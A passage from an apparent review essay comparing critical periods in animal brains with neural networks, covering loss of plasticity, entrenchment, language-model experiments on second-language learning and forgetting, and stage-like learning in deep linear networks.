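The model also accounts for a stranger result from 1972. The anatomist R. W. Guillery damaged a small area of the retina in an animal's open eye while the other eye was shut. The deprived eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the open eye had lost. Kleinman and colleagues imitated this by permanently preventing the open pathway from learning one pattern. When the deprivation ended, the deprived pathway learned that pattern and no others. A general loss of the ability to learn could not explain this,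 because the deprived pathway learned normally wherever it had no competitor.

### What reopens the pathway

Experimenters tried to repair the damage in kittens by closing the good eye. The equivalent in the simplified model is to silence pathway 1, which works at any point in training. In the damaged state, pathway 1 is at 0.98 and pathway 2 is at 0.02. When pathway 1 is silenced, the error returns and pathway 2 starts to grow. A reverse block of 2.3 units raises pathway 2's final strength to about 0.40, and one twice as long restores it to about 0.50.

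In kittens, reverse closure worked when it began at five weeks of age but had no effect when it began at fourteen. The published rule, which keeps the blocked pathway's output in the total, reproduces this difference, but the silenced model does not. Under the published rule, a reverse block helps while some error remains but has no effect after learning has finished, because pathway 1, though blocked, still supplies nearly the whole answer. The rule therefore matches the kitten results only because a closed eye keeps contributing to the output.

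The comparison separates two reasons why damage might last. In the model, pathway 2 never loses its capacity to change. It stays weak because the total is already correct, which leaves no error to learn from. A fourteen-week-old kitten with its good eye shut has to rely on the other eye, yet its cortex still does not adapt. Competition can explain why ordinary input fails to repair the damage, but explaining why forced use also fails requires something that limits plasticity itself, as the biological brakes do.

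### Depth and data

A pathway's growth depends on its own strength only if the pathway has more than one layer. In a one-layer version of the example, both pathways would share the remaining error equally once the block ended, and pathway 2 would finish at about 0.26. With two layers it finishes at 0.02, and with three at 0.012. Adding layers increases the advantage of whichever pathway is already ahead. Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 2 to 13 layers, which agrees with the earlier finding that blur harms deeper image networks more.

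The two pathways always reached the correct combined output, so this model could not show how a deficit affects performance on new examples. To study that, Kleinman and colleagues trained a single-pathway linear network to fill in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known entries. A network can do this only if the table has a simple underlying structure, such as one built from five basic patterns. They first trained the network on a table built from ten patterns, then switched to the one built from five.

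If the switch came early, a three-layer network recovered and filled in the missing entries well. After a long first phase, it kept some of the old patterns, and its predictions stayed worse even after 30,000 more epochs. Starting with a simpler table, built from two patterns, did no harm. A long first phase also did no harm if the network had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries to learn from. When few entries are known, many different tables fit them, so the network can get every known entry right without losing its old patterns, but more data rules those solutions out.

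A one-layer network showed no critical period in this task, but it cannot use the known entries to infer the missing ones, so its guesses were equally poor with or without a deficit. These experiments also started every deficit at the beginning of training and varied only its length. They show that a long deficit at the start can do lasting harm, but not whether an equally long one later would do the same.

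Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on the depth of a network and the structure of its data, and offer this as an alternative to the biochemical explanation. Their conclusion holds for their models but goes too far as an alternative explanation for animals. The models show that this kind of pattern does not require biochemistry, but the experiments on perineuronal nets show that the brakes do affect the window in at least some animals.

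### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning in general. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this trouble learning new tasks, called loss of plasticity, from forgetting how to do old ones. The version published in *Nature* (2024) reports that standard methods gradually lose plasticity over a long series of tasks, until a deep network learns no better than a shallow one.

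A critical period is a different finding from loss of plasticity and requires a different experiment. To look for loss of plasticity, a researcher trains a network for a long time on good data, with no deficit, then checks how quickly it learns something new. The two-pathway model has a critical period without any decline in its learning rate, so a critical period can occur without loss of plasticity.

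Loss of plasticity could cause a critical period if it happened early and fast enough, just as a sharp cut in the learning rate could. But the most detailed work on language models suggests that their plasticity declines slowly.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

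At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, because knowing other languages helped. Later they all got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to the onset:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of weights, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies *T* by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the study, and some of the smaller models did not fit the line closely.

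The decline also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so it does not require sudden changes of task. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up at the start of each block, which rules out a falling learning rate as the cause. However, the changes were small. Even the early improvement was little more than 1.5 per cent in the largest model. A slow drift of this size, after many billions of tokens, is unlikely to explain why 40 epochs of blur can permanently damage an image network.

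Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the loss of plasticity. Some units become dormant, meaning that they respond to almost no input, and they stay dormant because they then receive almost no learning signal. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) also describes duplicate units, which learn to do the same job and so waste capacity. *SingularClip* (2026) also lists the fall in the effective learning rate as the weights grow. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that before a network fails at a new task, the loss function becomes almost flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

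None of these is a reliable sign on its own. In the experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, the average size of the weights fell for twelve cycles while learning got worse. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that a network treated with one method for reviving dormant units ended with 62.3 per cent of its units dormant, compared with 50.0 per cent in an untreated network. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Lyle and colleagues have argued that the loss of plasticity can have several independent causes, which would explain why the search for a single measure has failed.

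Pawlak's reset results fit a low effective learning rate better than dormant units as the main cause of the damage from blur. Pawlak found that raising the learning rate nearly closed the gap. If dormant units were the main cause, this should have done little, because a higher rate multiplied by almost no learning signal is still almost nothing.

Golatkar and colleagues found some evidence that the effective learning rate doesn't fully explain why the window closes. When they applied weight decay for the first 50 epochs, accuracy improved by 1.92 percentage points. When they applied it from epoch 50 instead, it kept the weights smaller and so raised the effective rate later in training, but accuracy improved by only 0.24 points. The higher rate did not reopen the window. Both this result and Pawlak's could be correct, because Golatkar's deficit was a lack of weight decay and Pawlak's was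 blur, and the two windows may close for different reasons.

Loss of plasticity can also be prevented. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally gives new random weights to a few that contribute little. This kept networks learning, and they conclude in *Nature* that the loss is not inherent in artificial networks. The method loosely resembles transplanting immature inhibitory cells into adult mice, which can open a new critical period. But the transplanted cells change the conditions under which existing connections learn, whereas the reset units do the learning themselves.

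### Entrenchment

The idea that learning itself can make a network rigid is older than the recent work on plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trace it to studies from 2000, including one by Ellis and Lambon Ralph. Psychologists at the time were using small networks, called connectionist models, to study how people learn words and other skills. In this kind of rigidity, called entrenchment, what a network learns first becomes built into its weights and resists later change.

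The shape of a unit's response can cause this. Many connectionist models used units whose output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For an output *o*, the learning step for the unit's incoming weights is proportional to *o*(1 − *o*), which is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If early training pushes the output to 0.99, the unit will learn about 25 times more slowly from the same error than it would at 0.5, even though the learning rate is unchanged.

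The image networks in the blur experiments mostly used a different kind of unit, with no upper limit on its output, so this mechanism cannot explain their critical period. Early features could still become entrenched if they remain useful enough that later training builds on them instead of replacing them. Achille and colleagues give some direct evidence for this. A network's first layer consists of small filters that each respond to a simple pattern. After training on sharp pictures, many filters respond to fine detail. After a long period of training on blurred pictures, they respond only to smooth, coarse patterns, and they stay that way when the pictures become sharp.

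*Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech networks, uses the contrast between blurred and upside-down pictures to argue that entrenchment is concentrated in the low-level representations on which everything else depends. The Fisher measurements do not fit this neatly, because they showed the largest lasting change in the middle layers and little in the lowest. Both could be right if the first layer carries the same amount of information after blur but about coarser patterns.

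Entrenchment differs from a general loss of plasticity because it is selective. An entrenched network should be slow to replace its early features but still learn a new task that can use them. A network that has lost plasticity should be slow at both. To test this, a researcher could train a network on blurred images, then switch to sharp images and train it on one new task that needs fine detail and another that needs only overall shape and colour. If the network were slow only at the task that needs fine detail, entrenchment would be the better explanation.

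Of these accounts, entrenchment comes closest to Knudsen's description of the brain, in which early connections are easy to modify but settle into a stable pattern with experience. Later learning can still happen within that pattern. Achille and colleagues call Knudsen's description largely compatible with their own results, but it is general enough that many kinds of system could fit it.

### Cause or mechanism

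The table compares these explanations with what is known about animals. It leaves out Fisher information, a measurement that could accompany any of the explanations.

| Explanation | Why the damage lasts | Nearest finding in animals | What should undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The stronger pathway already gives the right answer, so no error remains | Two eyes compete for the same cortical cells | Silencing the stronger pathway |
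| Loss of plasticity | Units go dormant, or steps become too small to matter | Molecular brakes limit change in the adult cortex | Resetting idle units or raising the learning rate |
| Entrenchment | Early features persist and later learning builds on them | Connections settle into a stable pattern | Resetting the layers that hold those features |

There is a fair case that networks with two inputs behave like animals for similar reasons. Depriving one pathway early lets the other take over, a local gap in the stronger pathway lets the weaker one regain influence, and depriving both leaves them balanced. The first two results have close counterparts in animals, and the third has a partial one. The equations explain why the network behaves this way, so the case doesn't rest only on matching curves. It would be stronger if blurring both inputs of an ordinary, nonlinear two-input network also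 produced less imbalance than blurring one.

That case does not extend to the original blur experiment, in which the network had no second input to take over. A broader version of the idea might cover both. In the linear models, an early solution persists because it removes the error that would have driven the network to a better one. An image network that has learned from blurred pictures may likewise fit its training labels without learning fine detail. If so, the damage from blur should shrink as the number of training pictures grows, as it did when the table had more known entries. Repeating the blur experiment with training sets of different sizes would test this.

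No one has shown that the window closes by a similar mechanism in networks and brains. The closest candidate is the learning rate, since raising it lets a network recover from blur much as removing a brake restores plasticity in an adult rat. But reversing almost anything that slows learning would have a similar effect. The brain also builds its perineuronal nets partly in response to experience, whereas the learning-rate schedule is fixed in advance. Weight growth is a better match in this respect, because training produces it. To show that it acts as a brake, a researcher would have to hold weight size and the learning rate constant and find that the window stays open.

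Achille and colleagues go further and suggest that the loss of connections in the cortex could result from the way early learning distributes information, rather than cause the decline in plasticity. The biological mechanisms would then have evolved to suit a constraint that affects any learning system. Their network results are compatible with this but cannot establish it, because the networks never lose connections. Neuroscientists would have to test it in animals, for example by preventing the loss of connections and checking whether the window still closes on time.

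## Testing the analogy on language learning

If critical periods come from a constraint on any learning system, as Achille and colleagues suggest, language models should have them too. Age has two well-known effects on language learning in people, and researchers can test for them in a network by training it on the same sequence of languages. Most of these experiments have found neither effect, so the prediction from the analogy has mostly failed for language.

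### Two effects of age in people

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up with a stronger accent and weaker grammar than people who started earlier. Age also affects the loss of a first language. Young children who emigrate and stop hearing their first language can forget it altogether, but adults rarely do.

Both effects fit the definition of a critical period fairly well. In second-language learning, the deficit is a lack of early exposure to the language, and later immersion is an attempt to repair it. In first-language loss, exposure ends, and this does more damage when it happens early.

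Eric Lenneberg argued in *Biological Foundations of Language* (1967) that the critical period for learning language ends as the brain matures, especially as the left hemisphere comes to dominate language. Johnson and Newport (1989), in *Critical Period Effects in Second Language Learning*, asked Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Those who had arrived at a later age did worse. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, tested about 670,000 English speakers and estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17 and then falls.

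Researchers disagree about the shape of the decline. In *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2021), van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued for a steady decline that differs between kinds of learner. If the decline is steady, no particular age marks the end of a period, so "critical period" would be a poor name for it. Researchers broadly accept that the age of first exposure matters, but many doubt that maturation is the whole reason. Adults may learn less because they have fewer chances of immersion or care less about fitting in, and a few learn a new language extremely well.

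The best-known evidence on first-language loss comes from international adoptees. Pallier and colleagues (2003) tested adults who were born in Korea and raised by French adoptive families. The adoptees no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. More sensitive tests can still detect traces of the language. *Lost but not erased* cites studies in which Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. So whether an early loss appears complete depends on the test, as it did for the kittens.

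### What a single network could refute

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) identifies two strong claims about critical period effects that researchers could test with neural networks. The strong innate claim is that the effects require built-in constraints on learning. A general-purpose network that showed the effects without such constraints would refute it. The strong experiential claim is that every successful statistical learner will show the effects, because learning itself uses up plasticity. This claim would be false if a network learned successfully without showing them.

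The experiential claim grew out of work on entrenchment in small connectionist models. Few researchers hold either claim in its strong form, and many think maturation and experience both contribute. But people often argue as if one of the strong claims were true, for example when they treat the existence of age effects as evidence for an inborn grammar.

### Training models on two languages

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of language model from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token. RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in tokens hidden from its input. The researchers paired English with German, a related language, and with Finnish, an unrelated one. Each language had about 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models trained on each for six epochs.

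All the main tests were in English, because it has the best-studied benchmarks. The researchers therefore made English the second language when studying second-language learning, and the first language when studying language loss.

| Order of training | Person it imitates | English as the second language | English as the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Monolingual speaker | Best result | Keeps improving |
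| Both languages alternately from the start | Bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than one language after the other | About as good as when English is the second language |
| One language, then the other | Late learner who loses contact with the first language | Slightly better than learning both from the start | Almost entirely lost |
| One language, then both | Late learner who keeps using the first language | Worse than dropping the first language in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |
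| One language, then the other with a penalty on weight change | Late learner with reduced plasticity | Much worse | Partly kept |

They measured the models' English in three ways. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text it is predicting, so lower is better. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and the model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GLUE is a collection of comprehension tasks, which the model attempts after some further training.

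A human-like model would have learned English better when trained on English from the start. These models did slightly better, or at least no worse, when trained on German or Finnish first. Constantinescu and colleagues then extended training from six epochs per language to 48, in case six were too few for a critical period to end. The two orders of training gave almost the same result, though this experiment had only one run per condition.

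The models also lost their first language, an effect machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They rapidly lost almost all their English once training switched to German or Finnish. When German or Finnish came first, the loss was similar, even after the first phase was extended to 48 epochs. GLUE scores fell less than BLiMP scores, probably because the extra training before the GLUE tasks let the models relearn some English.

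A further experiment trained GPT-2 on a wider range of first languages, from Dutch to Korean, with 100 million tokens each. It also included Java, a programming language. A first language closer to English usually improved perplexity slightly. The differences on BLiMP, which tests English grammar, looked almost random, and Java prepared the model for it better than most human languages did. The failure to find a critical period is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of German and Finnish.

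The learning rate is a more serious worry. It fell during each phase, and the researchers reset it to its starting value when the second language began, as engineers usually do in fine-tuning. A similar reset removed most of the damage from blur in Pawlak's image networks. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the reset may have artificially raised their models' plasticity. The experiment is worth repeating with a single schedule for both languages, but if late learners then did worse, the schedule itself could be the cause.

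### Building the effect in

Constantinescu and colleagues next tried to produce the missing effects by reducing plasticity after the first language. They used elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks. The training program estimates how much each weight matters to the first language, using Fisher information, and then penalises changes to the important weights:

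*L* = *L*₂ + λ Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

Here *L*₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *v*ᵢ is its value at the end of first-language training, *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, training proceeds as usual.

An invented example with a single weight shows what the penalty does. Suppose the first language left the weight at 0, and the second language has a loss of (*w* − 1)², so its best value is 1. The total loss is then lowest at

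*w* = 1 / (1 + λ*F*)

The weight stops at 0.5 if λ*F* is 1 and at 0.1 if λ*F* is 9. Further training makes no difference, because moving closer to 1 would raise the total loss. A low learning rate would only slow the weight down, and with enough time it would still reach 1.

The language models behaved the same way. With the penalty, second-language performance levelled off quickly and improved little even over 48 epochs. The models partly retained their first language, and a stronger penalty preserved more of it but left them almost unable to learn the second. Keeping the first language at a monolingual level raised the second-language loss by about 1.5, so the model gave the correct token, on a geometric average, less than a quarter of the probability it otherwise would have.

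Constantinescu and colleagues set λ to 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa, values at which each model performed roughly equally well in the two languages. They did not compare the models' grammar with that of human late learners. A person who moves abroad at thirty usually keeps their first language and still learns a good deal of the new one, and it is not clear that any value of λ would produce the same result in a model.

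The experiment shows that a single change can produce both effects, so they need not have separate causes, but it explains little else. The penalty pulls the weights back towards values that suit the first language, so it was always likely to preserve that language at the expense of the second. The researchers also chose when to apply the penalty, so the model cannot explain why a window closes at a particular age. It is not a pure model of maturation either, because the Fisher values depend on what the network has learned.

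The penalty also serves as a check on the experiment. The tests detected the loss of plasticity it caused, so the absence of an effect under ordinary training is unlikely to be due to insensitive tests.

Researchers should also check that the penalty is strong enough to have a real effect. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, applied it to a two-layer GPT-2 with about 7 million weights, which learned English from 2,490 sentences and then German or Finnish from the same number. The penalty reduced the movement of important weights by only about 6 per cent and barely changed how the model's main layers represented sentences.

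Benymon and colleagues used a λ of 20, the same value as for the larger GPT-2. Without the penalty, the Fisher-weighted movement of the weights was 0.00035 for German. If that figure is the sum in the formula, the penalty would have added only 0.007 to a loss that is normally several units for a model this poorly trained. They suggest that the penalty may have been too weak. They ran each condition once and never varied when the second language began, so, as they say, the study does not test for a critical period.

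### Speech and individual grammar rules

Children learn to speak before they learn to read, so a text model may be the wrong kind of learner to test. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained a speech model called HuBERT on recordings of adults talking to young children. HuBERT learns without transcripts, by predicting computer-assigned labels for short stretches of sound. They used 106.5 hours of each language for the English and Japanese pair, and 81.6 hours of each for the English and French pair.

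Koga and colleagues also tried many more starting points for the second language. They saved ten checkpoints between 5,000 and 120,000 steps into training on the first language, then trained each on the second for another 120,000 steps. Each test used three short clips, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig". The model was correct if its internal activity was more similar for the two matching clips than for a mismatched pair.

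Starting the second language later did not reduce accuracy and usually improved it. When English was the first language, models with more English training tended to lose more of it after the switch, while models that had stopped English training early got better at English while training on the other language. Humans show the opposite pattern in both cases.

But the late starters had several advantages. They had more training in total, and Koga and colleagues note that longer training in either language improved the ability to tell sounds apart. Each checkpoint also supplied the labels for the next phase, and a better-trained checkpoint probably supplied better labels. The results on language loss have a similar problem, because a model that has learned only a little English can't lose much of it. These advantages could be hiding a small disadvantage of starting late, though there is no positive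 evidence of one.

Models trained first on Japanese or French did worse in English than models trained only on English, though both had 120,000 steps of English training. This is some evidence that learning another language first does harm, but the harm was greatest when the first phase was short. If training on the first language gradually closed a window for learning a second, a longer first phase should have done more harm.

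A critical period that affects only some parts of grammar might also not show up in an average score. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked separately at the grammatical rules that psychologists had used to study people. Learning differed from rule to rule, but the differences mostly did not resemble the human effects.

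### Traces of a forgotten language

The most interesting positive result comes from *Lost but not erased*, which imitates international adoption by training speech-recognition networks with 109 million weights on English, French or German, then switching them abruptly to another of the three. The researchers had about 1,000 hours of recordings per language and trained at least three networks per condition.

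After a network switched from German to French, its accuracy in German fell to 25.9 per cent within 4,000 updates. A network given shuffled input scored 25.4 per cent, so the switched network was no longer getting useful information from the German audio. After the same total amount of training, it scored 93.6 per cent in French, against 93.7 per cent for a network trained only on French, so there was no sign that starting French late did lasting harm.

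The network still retained some benefit from its earlier training on German, though. When the researchers trained it on German again, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than a network that had never been trained on German. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than one trained on English and then French, so the advantage did not come merely from earlier training on another language.

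To find where the trace was stored, the researchers swapped layers between networks that had been trained on German speech and networks that had not. Swapping the lowest layers, which process sound before the network distinguishes individual speech sounds, removed most of the advantage. A direct comparison of the networks' internal activity pointed to the same layers but could not clearly separate a trace of German from a general benefit of training on a related language, so the relearning test is the stronger evidence.

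The researchers describe these results as critical-period effects, but a lasting trace of early data is not enough to show a critical period. They did not test whether the same amount of German would leave a smaller trace if a network received it later in training. They varied the timing only by changing the length of the first phase, and on average the trace was largest after a first phase of 5,000 to 6,700 updates, not after the longest phase they tried.

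The researchers also describe their network as having fixed plasticity, because they left out the usual fall in the learning rate. But the rate rose steadily over the first 12,000 updates, and the language changed after 8,400 at most. Unless they restarted the schedule, the rate was still rising when the network switched languages, so the experiment did not test a constant rate throughout. If so, the surviving trace is more impressive, because later training took larger steps and still didn't erase it.

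### Growing working memory

The human effects may also have an explanation other than experience or a fixed loss of plasticity. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn grammar well because they can hold only a little in mind at once, which leads them to notice small, regular patterns. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki tested this idea in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (2025) by giving a small GPT-2 a memory that grew during training.

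When a language model predicts a word, it gives each earlier word a score that determines how much attention that word receives. Mita and colleagues lowered the score by *m* for every position between the two words, then reduced *m* after each epoch:

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) × *r*^*t*

They started *m* at 1 and set *r* to 0.6. At first, a word five positions back loses 5 points, which divides its weight by about 150 before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. After five epochs, *m* is about 0.08, and a word at that distance loses only about a third of its weight.

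The researchers trained the models on 5 million words of speech to children and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model with a growing memory averaged 62.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.5 per cent for an ordinary model, 56.8 per cent for one with a fixed memory limit, and 50 per cent for guessing. The growing memory gave a similar advantage when the models were trained on Wikipedia articles instead, so the benefit did not depend on the simple way adults talk to children.

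Mita and colleagues also reversed the schedule, so that memory shrank during training. This model scored 56.5 per cent, no better than the ordinary one, so the direction of the change seems to matter. The growing memory raised accuracy on the correct form of pronouns from 70.8 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy on sentences that leave out repeated words fell from 73.3 to 43.1 per cent. Every model stayed close to chance on subject–verb agreement.

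The researchers found that starting with a limited memory can help a small model learn some kinds of grammar. They say the growing memory replicates the critical-period effect in first-language learning, but the study did not compare early and late exposure, because every model received language from the beginning. As with elastic weight consolidation, the researchers also built the developmental change into the model, so the result cannot show where such a change comes from in people.

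### What a negative result means

The results from ordinary training are strong evidence against the strong experiential claim that every successful learner will show the effects. A defender could reply that these models have not learned well enough to count as successful. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in 75 per cent of the BLiMP pairs, while people agree with the benchmark's answers 89 per cent of the time. Constantinescu and colleagues do not expect better models of the same type to behave differently, but say someone should check.

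We can learn much less about people from these results. Muller and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects in second-language grammar are not driven by experience alone. But the absence of these effects in a network shows only that experience alone does not produce them in every learner. Experience alone may still produce them in people, whose brains learn differently.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the inference is. Suppose someone thinks the human effects are equally likely to come mainly from maturation or mainly from experience. If maturation is responsible, they give a probability of 0.95 that a network will show no effect, since the network does not mature. If experience is responsible, they still give a probability of 0.75, because networks differ from people in many ways. Finding no effect would then raise their probability that maturation is mainly responsible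 only from 0.5 to about 0.56. To learn more, they would need a network similar enough to a child to make the 0.75 much lower.

Constantinescu and colleagues also call their results weak evidence for an innate mechanism. They argue that, without other information, we should expect people and language models to share the general properties of language learners. Anyone who thinks that experience ends the critical period in people but not in models should therefore say which difference between them is responsible. *Lost but not erased* argues instead that experience should be the default explanation, and that supporters of maturation should show what maturation adds.

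Neither default is convincing. People and language models differ in ways that could easily matter, so there is little reason to assume they share this property. A trace that survives in a network shows that experience could leave similar traces in adoptees, but not that experience explains the difference between early and late learners. It is more useful to ask both sides for a testable difference.

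The networks' failure to show the human effect in second-language learning is fairly informative, because they were able to learn both languages. First-language loss is a poor test, because ordinary networks forget whatever they stop practising, whether they stop early or late. They lack the more general human ability to keep old knowledge while learning something new, so they could hardly have kept a first language even when exposure to it stopped late.

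The deficit may also differ between people and networks. Adults who emigrate can still think, remember or talk to themselves in their first language, so their exposure never quite stops, whereas a network's stops completely. When Constantinescu and colleagues kept some first-language text in the second phase, the models retained the language. A little practice of this kind might therefore partly explain why adults retain their first language. Researchers could test this by training a model on first-language text it generates itself.

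A researcher who wants to explain why an analogy failed should propose a difference like this and then test it. Guest and Martin's complaint about explaining away mismatches applies to anyone who skips the test. Until someone finds the effects under ordinary training, it is wrong to say that these models have a critical period for language.

### Why image networks and language models could differ

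The results on blurred pictures still stand despite the failure in language models, because the experiments used very different deficits as well as different networks. Blur removes information, whereas German is a complete language with much that a model can reuse in English, such as the links between words far apart in a sentence. In this respect, learning German first is more like training on upside-down pictures, which did no lasting harm to image networks.

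Degrading the text would be a closer match for blur. A researcher could remove word endings from English text, or scramble the word order, for an equal length of time early or late in training, then restore normal text and continue training until the scores stopped changing. If early damage lasted and late damage did not, the difference between the existing studies would be due mainly to the kind of deficit they used. If neither lasted, language models might really be harder to damage.

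The switch also affects the loss differently in the two cases. The labels stay the same when blurred pictures become sharp, so a network may have little error left to learn from. When the text changes from German to English, most of the model's predictions become wrong, and the large errors cause large changes to its weights. This could explain both why the model learns English well and why it forgets German.

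The amount of data may matter too. In Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks, a long first phase did no harm when the network later had enough examples to rule out its old solution. The main language experiments used 600 million tokens per language, while the image networks had 50,000 training pictures. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier connectionist models became entrenched because they were tiny, while modern ones may have enough spare capacity to learn a second language without interference from the first. Training the same language model on much less text, and then a much smaller model on the same text, would help separate the effects of data and model size.

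## Carrying over stages and orderings of learning

Besides the critical period, two of the most common concepts that researchers have borrowed from the study of children are the stage and the easy-to-hard order, the idea that learners do best when simple material comes first. Neither definition mentions experience, so both pass the deletion test. A researcher still has to decide which similarity between children and networks they are claiming and then test it.

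### What a stage claims

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory made the term "stage" famous in child psychology, held that children pass through stages in a fixed order. He thought each stage brings a new kind of thinking and reorganises what the child already knows. A young child who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall one will usually say there is now more water. An older child can explain why the amount hasn't changed and, on Piaget's view, should also reason differently about number and weight. But children often master one of these tasks well before another, which casts some doubt on the claim that each stage reorganises what they know.

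Each part of the claim needs its own test in a network. To check for a fixed order, a researcher can train several networks from different random weights and compare the order in which they learn. Checking for reorganisation requires looking inside the network. A new kind of ability is harder to establish, because the choice of score can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its share of perfect answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

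*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a long debate over whether the sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Some studies have found jumps on measures that give partial credit, so scoring does not explain every case. But anyone who reports a stage should show it on such a measure.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

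*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018; published in *PNAS* in 2019) gives the clearest account of stage-like learning. Its network takes the name of a living thing, such as a canary or an oak, as input and learns to predict that thing's properties. The network has two layers of weights and, like the two-pathway model, only multiplies and adds.

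Some distinctions in the training data explain more than others. Knowing whether something is an animal or a plant tells you about many of its properties, while knowing whether an animal is a bird or a fish tells you about fewer. If *s* is the strength of a distinction in the data, ε its small starting strength in the network, and τ a constant that depends on the learning rate, the time needed to learn it is about

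*t* = (τ / *s*) × ln(*s* / ε) with two layers of weights

*t* = τ × ln(*s* / ε) with one layer

The network learns strong distinctions much sooner than weak ones if it has two layers, but learns them all at about the same time if it has one. Suppose the animal–plant distinction has a strength of 2, the bird–fish distinction has a strength of 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001. When the two-layer network has learned 90 per cent of the first, it has learned only about 12 per cent of the second. A one-layer network would reach 90 per cent on both at the same time.

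The two-layer network also learns each distinction fairly suddenly, after a period of almost no visible progress. Smaller starting weights lengthen this period but not the transition, so how abrupt a stage looks depends partly on a setting an engineer chose.

The theory also explains some temporary mistakes. A network that can distinguish animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, treats the canary and the salmon alike. Since only the canary flies, the network gives the salmon a score of about a half for flying, and the score drops to zero only when the network learns the finer distinction. A one-layer network never makes such mistakes. Saxe and colleagues compare them with children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody taught them.

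Psychologists have long argued that children, too, learn broad distinctions before fine ones and go through long plateaus followed by abrupt change. One small model therefore matches several findings about children, which suggests a shared cause in how a layered learner learns about a world whose categories form a hierarchy. But the match is qualitative, and the paper does not fit its curves to measurements from individual children. The mathematics also assumes very small starting weights and slow learning.

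The theory also predicts that if neighbouring middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ sharply enough, the distinctions between them become the strongest and the network learns them first. People similarly learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". In this model, the order comes from the environment rather than a timetable, so two children, or two networks, should share an order only if their environments have a similar structure.

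The model gives little support to the third part of Piaget's claim. When the network learns to separate birds from fish, it keeps using the distinction between animals and plants. The new distinction adds detail to what the network had already learned without reorganising it.

### How to find a stage boundary

Kendiukhov reviews developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form and change during training. Most other interpretability work examines a network after training. One problem for the field is how to divide a training run into stages without deciding in advance which abilities to look for.

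Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure called the local learning coefficient. It reflects how freely the weights could change without making the loss worse. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best, then for small ε, leaving out a slowly changing factor,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

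where λ is the coefficient. For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings within ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient means that more changes are harmless, and in that sense the network is simpler.

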